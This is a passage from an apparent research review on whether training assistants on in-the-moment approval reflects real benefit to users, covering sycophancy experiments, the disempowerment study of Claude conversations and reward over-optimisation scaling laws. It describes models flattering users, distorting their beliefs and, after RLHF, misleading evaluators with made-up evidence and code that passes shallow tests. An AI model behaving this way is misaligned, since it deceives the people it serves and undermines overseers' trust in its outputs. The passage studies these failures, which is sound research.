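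A simulated user is also a proxy, and one that looks reasonable can be badly wrong. In the Minecraft study, real people had built 42% of a house after five minutes. A simulated player trained only to maximise the reward had built 96%, and one trained to imitate people had built 17%. Only a combination of imitation and planning came close, at 44%. The researchers could see these errors because houses are easy to measure, but they would have no such check on a simulation of somebody deciding whether to leave a marriage.

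A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator. If simulated users answer every question without complaint, the assistant isn't penalized for asking, and it will learn to ask too many. Partly for this reason, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives its simulated users limited patience. It also tests the assistant on real participants, who decide for themselves when to stop answering.

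Defenders can reply that a simulator only has to improve on the alternative. Assistants trained against imperfect simulators did better with real people in the shop, the writing study and Minecraft. But those tasks all took minutes and had clear definitions of success.

Measuring real outcomes avoids the need for a simulator, but it is slow and the data are noisy. Suppose better advice raises the share of users who reach their goal from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer would have to follow up with about 9,800 users of each version of the model. A large product has enough users, but the result would apply to the version as a whole, not to any particular reply. People who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who don't, and asking about their lives raises privacy concerns.

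Anderson and colleagues accept most of this. They suggest voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later that collect as little data as possible. They would use these first for evaluation, and for training only once validated. That order makes sense because a measure far too noisy to train a model can still help compare two versions of one.

### Coming back is not the same as being better off

Return visits are a delayed signal that is easy to collect, but they don't necessarily measure benefit. The user who wants reassurance might return to a soothing assistant every night for two months, while a candid one might persuade them to ask the other person directly and stop coming back. The soothing assistant would score higher on retention, even though the user may well decide later that the candid one was more helpful.

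Users who keep returning to an assistant may be benefiting from it, as when someone studies a language with one every day. Retention alone doesn't show whether they are, so a developer needs a separate measure, such as whether users made progress towards a goal they stated at the start. The developer also has to follow up with people who stopped using the product, because it didn't help some of them and others no longer needed it.

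### Who decides what counts as a good outcome

The most serious objection to this view is that somebody has to choose which outcome counts. In the shopping study, the researchers gave each customer a requirement, so there was nothing to dispute. But an assistant trained to increase users' savings would advise someone like the meal-kit founder against the plan, while one trained to increase life satisfaction might encourage it. Either way, a company's idea of a good life would influence the advice millions of people receive, and most of them wouldn't notice.

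One answer is that every training objective involves choosing an outcome. Developers who train on approval choose satisfaction at the end of the turn, and they do so without telling anyone. Developers can't avoid choosing, then, but their choices aren't necessarily equally intrusive. An assistant that gives people what they ask for at least leaves the decision with them.

Anderson and colleagues rely mainly on consent. Users would opt in, choose the role, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to leave. They concede that defaults, labels and interface wording can still steer people, and want these audited. The right to overrule the assistant creates a further difficulty. A user who chooses the coach in a calm moment may dismiss it in an anxious one, when they most need it. If dismissing it is easy, the outcome again depends on momentary approval, but if it is hard, the mode is paternalistic.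 The people who most enjoy being flattered may also not opt in.

Assistance games and empowerment are alternatives that don't require the developer to name a good outcome. In an assistance game, the goal comes from the user, but the formula represents it with a single $\theta$, even though the user's goal may change within two years. Empowerment doesn't depend on the user's goals at all. This protects the user's freedom, but an assistant trained on empowerment might help the founder quickly draft a good resignation letter without ever mentioning the £15 loss on each customer.

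## Whether approval in the moment tracks benefit

Real outcomes take time to appear and people disagree about which ones count, so developers have good reason to keep training on what raters and users think of a reply when they read it. This works only if people are more likely to approve of a reply that helps them than one that doesn't.

Let $h$ be the chance that a user approves of a reply that will benefit them, and $f$ the chance that they approve of one that won't. If approval earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average rewards are $h$ and $f$. In the simplest case, where all helpful replies share the first chance and all unhelpful ones the second, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a helpful reply by

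$$\exp\!\big((h-f)/\beta\big)$$

With $h = 0.8$, $f = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the values of $h$ and $f$ are swapped, the odds fall by the same factor. Careless ratings bring $h$ and $f$ closer together, which makes training less effective, but training makes replies worse on average only when $f$ exceeds $h$.

People who defend training on approval expect $h$ to exceed $f$ for nearly all requests. They argue that users know what they wanted and notice most failures, and that their mistakes should average out over millions of ratings. Critics expect the gap to shrink where users can't check an answer, and to reverse where the worse answer is more pleasant to read. The two sides disagree most about personal advice. The GPT-4o episode and Meta's experiment with hearts both showed that approval can rise while other measures of quality fall, but neither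 included a measurement of what happened to the users.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the critics' prediction on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of its three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. In each dispute, the forum's users had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o's reply had supported the poster. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the poster's actions or one that agreed with the forum's users.

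In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or opposed them. The table gives the estimated effect of taking their side rather than opposing them, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
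|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read endorsing replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also gave those replies higher ratings and trusted the adviser more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

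In one of the experiments, half the participants were told that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them. But the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the dispute, so trusting a reply less did not stop it from influencing them.

In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly explain why users didn't rate the endorsing model lower. When participants wrote about their impressions, 7% of those who had talked to the endorsing model called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the critical model. The endorsing model invited users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Users couldn't easily notice this omission because they were hearing only their own side.

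These results fit the critics' prediction, but users may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. The researchers instructed one live model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable. They did not include a neutral version to separate these effects, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement.

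Nobody outside the live conversations judged who had been at fault, either. Some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case an apology would not have benefited them. The imagined disputes avoid this problem by using the forum's verdict, but participants had nothing at stake in them. In all three experiments, the researchers measured intentions minutes after the advice and did not follow up to see whether anyone repaired a relationship or regretted not doing so.

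These ratings also differ from the comparisons that RLHF uses, because each participant saw only one kind of reply. A rater who reads an endorsing reply next to a critical one might notice what the endorsing reply leaves out, or might find it even more attractive by contrast.

### How much more often models endorse users

The most quoted figure from this research describes the models, not the participants. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This could mean a 49% relative increase or a difference of 49 percentage points, which are very different results.

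The paper's charts show that the unit is percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the chart shows the models differing from that baseline by an average of 48. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the human baseline is 0%, and the chart shows an average difference of 51%. A relative increase can't be calculated from zero, so these differences must be in points. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the advice chart this way, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

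The models therefore endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time on general advice, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 48% would have meant only about 58%. The paper doesn't explain the calculation behind its overall figure of 49. The simple average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to 49, but the 47 is the models' endorsement rate on a third dataset, of statements describing harmful actions, and has no human baseline.

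Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that the 87% covers only replies that GPT-4o labelled as explicitly endorsing or rejecting the user's actions. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies. Other ways of counting also showed models endorsing users much more than people did.

On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average, so they often failed to recognise fault that the forum considered clear. That figure alone can't show that they leaned towards the user, because the researchers made them choose between two verdicts, and a model choosing at random would have cleared the poster half the time.

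### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments with invented or recalled disputes don't show whether users reward harmful advice in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in conversations with Claude. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, defined three ways an assistant might disempower a user. It might distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a suspicion that a colleague is spying on them. The user might let it make moral judgements for them, or might hand over actions that should express their own values, such as deciding what to write to a partner.

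For each of the three, Claude Opus 4.5 graded conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had already removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a person's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because an error of one level can move a conversation across the line between mild and moderate, which the later analyses use as their cutoff.

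The researchers applied this procedure to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common severe category, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development.

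These rates measure potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back to say the words hadn't been their own. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

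To find out whether users approved of such conversations, the team examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The same pattern held within each domain, so it wasn't simply due to users rating conversations about some topics, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as debugging code.

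The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Most of the users with false beliefs still held them, so they saw no reason to complain.

This second finding is a problem for judgements made in hindsight as well as for approval in the moment. Someone who loses a friend after sending a cold message will probably work out that the advice was bad, but a person who comes to believe that their family is conspiring against them may never realise they were misled, and may still thank the assistant a year later.

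The ratings cannot show that users approved because of the distortion. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Few users give ratings, and those who do are unusual. The fall in approval after regret is partly a result of how the researchers measured regret. They identified it from what users wrote, and a user who has just complained in the chat is likely to press thumbs-down.

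### What a preference model rewarded

High ratings affect training only if the reward model learns to imitate them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons. The model was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model classified which were disempowering. The researchers used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of these. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share of its picks would rise as the sets grew.

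The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The researchers compared the preference model with two hypothetical ones, one that always picked a disempowering reply when it could and one that always avoided them, and it behaved like neither. It had not picked up users' tendency to give such replies a thumbs-up, perhaps because it had been trained on other data with honesty and harmlessness in mind. But it also did not reliably steer away from disempowering replies, even though safer ones were available.

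This is the most direct evidence on training in the study, and it is milder than the thumbs data would suggest. It covers one preference model and a set of artificial prompts. The judge was also noisy, sometimes giving different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or changing its verdict because a reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### When people want to hand over a decision

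Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may instead reflect a "robust human desire to defer". A tired person who asks for the exact words of a difficult email may want to be spared the decision. If so, their thumbs-up is an accurate sign that they got what they wanted.

Deference is disempowering, by the study's definition, only when it leads to a result that conflicts with the person's values. A good doctor's advice, for example, can serve a patient's values better than the patient's first idea would. The grades record only the potential for such a conflict, so the flagged conversations must include some that did the user no harm.

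The desire to defer explains some of the findings better than others. It fits users who ask for a script or ask who was right in an argument, because they are choosing to leave the wording or the judgment to the model. It fits the cases involving false beliefs poorly, because people who ask whether a colleague is spying on them presumably want to know the truth. Yet approval was above average in those cases too, and remained so after users had adopted the false belief.

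How a developer should respond depends on whether most of these users would still be content a month later. If they would, an assistant that keeps handing decisions back to them would be less helpful and rather tiresome. If most would come to regret it, their thumbs-up is a poor training reward. Asking the same users again after a month would show which is true for decisions and messages, but not for beliefs they never find reason to doubt.

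### An experiment on evaluators, and its failed replication

Approval can also fail more simply, when the person judging an answer can't find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that preference training made this worse. They gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They gave ten computing and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and let them run it on their own tests.

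The researchers trained models of about seven billion parameters with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. For the programs, they rewarded passing each problem's two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. For each task, people then judged 250 outputs from before and after training.

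| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely changed. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Their wrong programs often passed every test the students thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

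These figures are now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs might account for a large part of the results. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They reran only that experiment, so it is not known whether the other results would hold with the bugs fixed.

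One of the study's measurements concerns the evaluators more than the training, so the bugs probably affect it less. The students' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct, 0.59 with whether it passed the two simplest tests, and 0.63 with one another. Wen and colleagues used these figures to justify their reward. The figures also suggest that raters can agree because they looked at the same easy cases, so high agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

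### Impressions compared with measured results

Two randomised trials compared what people thought of AI assistance with what it did for them. Nobody trained a model on the participants' impressions, so the trials are evidence only about whether such impressions would make a good training signal.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who knew their projects well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the cut had been 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

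These programmers were experts who had finished the work and knew how it turned out, but they didn't know how long the same task would have taken without AI. Waiting for the result does not remove this source of error, because a person who sees an outcome still has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Showing RLHS's shoppers whether their purchase met the requirement worked partly because they could judge that without such a guess.

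The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many participants were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Such reluctance is a strong form of approval. These programmers may have correctly identified the tasks where AI helps most, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. They may also have come to find working without AI unpleasant, whatever the effect on their speed.

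In the second trial, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

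| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI | Students' own view of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower | No worse than the others |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference | Better than the others |

Both groups were too optimistic. The students with ordinary chat didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had learned more, though their exam results showed no gain. A developer who trained on these impressions would have correctly rewarded the tutor more than ordinary chat, but would have had no warning that ordinary chat left students worse off than their books did.

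Whether approval tracks benefit depends on which benefit we mean. A student who only wants tonight's homework finished is right to approve of the ordinary chat, but approving of it is a mistake if the student or the school cares more about the exam.

### Where approval and quality agree

Approval can still track benefit, and in three cases people's opinion and a separate measure of quality favoured the same system. InstructGPT's raters preferred a model that made up information about half as often as GPT-3 did. In the *CollabLLM* writing study, people were more satisfied with the trained assistant and spent less time on their documents. Players of the Minecraft game gave a higher rating to the assistant that saved simulated builders more work.

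In these tasks, the user could see much of what mattered before giving a rating. A Minecraft player knows where the walls of the house should go, and a writer can tell whether a paragraph makes their point. Approval is likely to track benefit equally well for a spreadsheet formula that either gives the right total or doesn't, a translation into the user's first language, or a shorter version of an email. A flattering answer also has little advantage here, because praising the user doesn't make a formula work.

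People may approve of a bad answer because they didn't check it, even when they could have. Wen and colleagues' students could run the programs, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded broken links that they could have clicked on. Developers can get better ratings by collecting them after people have checked the output, for example after a programmer has run the code rather than when it first appears on the screen.

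Advice about conflicts, health or money usually lacks these advantages. The user often can't verify the answer, the pleasant reply and the useful one may differ, and the benefit arrives after the rating. Users can still judge parts of some advice well. Someone who asks how to word an apology knows whether the draft sounds like them, even if they can't tell whether they owe an apology. A developer could use approval for the tone of such a reply and another signal for its substance. Han and colleagues similarly concluded that hearts were fit mainly for style.

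### A thumbs-down as a warning

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't carry equal amounts of information. Suppose 70% of an assistant's replies help the user. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a reply helped, given its rating. The approval rates in this table are invented to show three situations.

| Situation | Approval of helpful replies ($h$) | Approval of unhelpful replies ($f$) | Chance it helped, after thumbs-up | Chance it helped, after thumbs-down |
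|---|---|---|---|---|
| User can check | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |
| User often misses faults | 95% | 70% | 76% | 28% |
| User prefers the unhelpful reply | 80% | 90% | 67% | 82% |

In the second situation, users approve of nearly everything, so the developer learns almost nothing from a thumbs-up. It raises the chance that the response benefited the user only from 70% to 76%. A thumbs-down lowers that chance to 28%, because these users usually have a reason when they object.

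Evidence from real ratings partly supports using them this way. At Meta, new users were less likely to stay when thumbs-down ratings rose. In Sharma and colleagues' data, ratings were below average in conversations where users regretted what they had done or decided. A developer who examined those conversations would find real failures that they would miss by only counting thumbs-up ratings.

In the third situation, a thumbs-down is a false warning. It is evidence that the reply was helpful, because users are objecting to honest criticism. The meal-kit founder might have given one to the reply that pointed out the £15 loss. A developer can't tell from the rating which kind of objection a user has, so it is safer to send conversations with a thumbs-down to a reviewer than to subtract a point from the reward automatically. The absence of a thumbs-down isn't reassuring either, because users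 who have adopted a false belief will tend to give a thumbs-up or no rating.

### An experiment that would settle it

No study so far has trained one model on approval and another on benefit, given both to people making real decisions, and followed those people long enough to learn how they fared. RLHS came closest, but its participants made hypothetical purchases and saw the outcomes within minutes.

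A developer could run a simpler test first, without training a model. It would write several styles of reply to the same kind of request, such as endorsing, neutral and critical replies to people in a dispute at work, and give each user one at random. Users would rate the reply at once, then report a month later what they had done and whether they were glad of it. Where possible, the developer would also record an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the two colleagues still work together. If the styles with better results also got better ratings, approval would be a sound reward for that kind of request, but if they got worse ratings, training on approval would do harm.

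Random assignment would supply the comparison that METR's programmers lacked. The neutral style would show whether people like flattery or only dislike condemnation. Repeating the test on requests whose answers users can check, such as those for spreadsheet formulas, would show whether checking makes a difference, as the existing evidence suggests.

The full experiment would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same method and the same KL divergence from the reference model. One copy would learn from immediate ratings and the other from ratings or results a month later. Defenders of training on immediate approval predict that new users would fare about equally well with both. Critics predict that the first copy would get better ratings on the day and worse results afterwards, mainly on personal advice.

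A test with about 385 people per copy would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of users with a good result. Detecting smaller effects would take thousands. Ethics is a harder constraint than sample size, because researchers can't knowingly give people flattering advice about a serious illness or their life savings. They would have to limit the test to lower-stakes decisions and extrapolate to the most serious ones.

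## Whether stronger optimisation widens the gap

Among the replies a model ordinarily writes, those that get more approval may also benefit users more, but this correlation may break down once the model is trained to produce whichever replies get the most approval. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote, in a passage Lambert quotes, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

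The later wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong for language models. InstructGPT's developers trained the model to score well on a measure, and it made up information about half as often as before. A developer needs to know how long the real goal keeps improving as the measure rises, and what happens after that.

### Measuring the rise and fall

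Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect of stronger optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Checking every stage of training against people's judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

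They optimised using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which picks the response with the highest proxy score and leaves the policy unchanged. With $n$ samples per prompt, the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence from the reference model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

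$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly errors offset that gain. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented coefficients, with $a = 1$ for both methods and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

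| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 36 | −1.20 | 0.62 |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, far more than anyone would draw. Reinforcement learning can easily reach the same KL divergence, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It also needs much more divergence for the same improvement, so the same divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

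Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory required them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could go further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The researchers tried only those two sizes, and both are small by the standards of 2026.

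Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, selecting a response that scores one point higher on the proxy raises the true score by half a point on average. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

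Their experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. The researchers say the work's main limitation is that it leaves out the gap between those labels and what people want. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that copied their preferences perfectly would show no over-optimisation in this experiment, but users could still get worse advice.

### What later experiments changed

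The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO that train directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's verdicts instead of a gold score, and the curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not stop the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

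Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

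where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't bring more benefit, because the comparisons hold no more information about which responses are best.

Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Doubling the data allows about 0.7 more KL divergence, so a developer using best-of-n can roughly double $n$.

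Experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation in most settings. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The experiments reweighted or selected from sampled responses without training a policy, and the gold standard was again a model.

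### Rare, very large errors

Both sets of experiments showed a smooth peak. A worse failure is possible if the reward model occasionally overrates a response by a huge amount. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, so that one extreme value can dominate an average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examine this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), modelling the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the utility isn't, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. The KL penalty on such a policy is very small.

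Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. The reference model then writes a response overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a million attempts. A policy that writes such responses once in a hundred attempts gains at least about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference model. A policy can get the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015 if one in 100,000 of its responses is overrated by more than a million points. The other 99,999 can be exactly what the reference model would have written.

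If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, lowering $\beta$ raises utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these cases. Optimisation stays useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between goal and proxy. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful.

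Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Rewards for ordinary text from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token strings that would get undeservedly high scores from the seven-billion-parameter model, but the best one scored only about two points above average and was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for those models, but they don't show that the KL penalty is sufficient, since real errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates confident prose makes its errors on confident answers.

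For heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which is far larger when a policy makes a rare response common. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both policies, so the second policy's penalty is no longer close to zero. The paper's proofs cover errors with somewhat lighter tails than those in this example. In its experiments, which included deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, the higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

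### Which behaviours optimisation strengthens

The curves describe average quality, so they don't predict whether a model will become more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia give an exact condition for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL weight used here, so it is written as $1/\beta$ below.

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The KL-penalised solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. The behaviour's new frequency is therefore the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the old frequency gives

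$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's responses. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this means responses with it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than responses without it. The same condition applies to hedging and to saying goodbye.

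When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so comparing average rewards is enough. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the result of that comparison.

In a hypothetical prompt, the user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are clumsy and get a reward of 0, while one in ten is charming and gets 2. Every answer that corrects the user gets 0.5. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, so a developer might expect training to discourage them.

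| $\beta$ | Average $e^{r/\beta}$, agreeing | Average $e^{r/\beta}$, correcting | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 20% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 19.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 299 | 7.39 | 91.0% |

Weak training reduces agreement with the user, but the effect reverses as $\beta$ drops just below 1, and by 0.25 nearly every answer agrees. Best-of-n sampling shows the same reversal. With two samples, agreement falls to about 7%, because an answer that corrects the user scores higher than a clumsy one that agrees. It rises to about 28% with 16 samples and 73% with 64, because a larger set is likely to include a charming answer that agrees. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would therefore wrongly conclude that optimisation eliminates sycophancy.

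Optimisation has little agreement to amplify if the reference model almost never agrees with the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often the model agrees is proportional to the share of responses that agree multiplied by the share that don't, here $0.2 \times 0.8$. A model that is confident of a fact, whatever the user believes, is therefore partly protected from this effect.

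### How raters' preferences tilt the reward

Optimisation can amplify agreement only if the reward already favours it. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, the reward favours agreement on average if and only if the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive.

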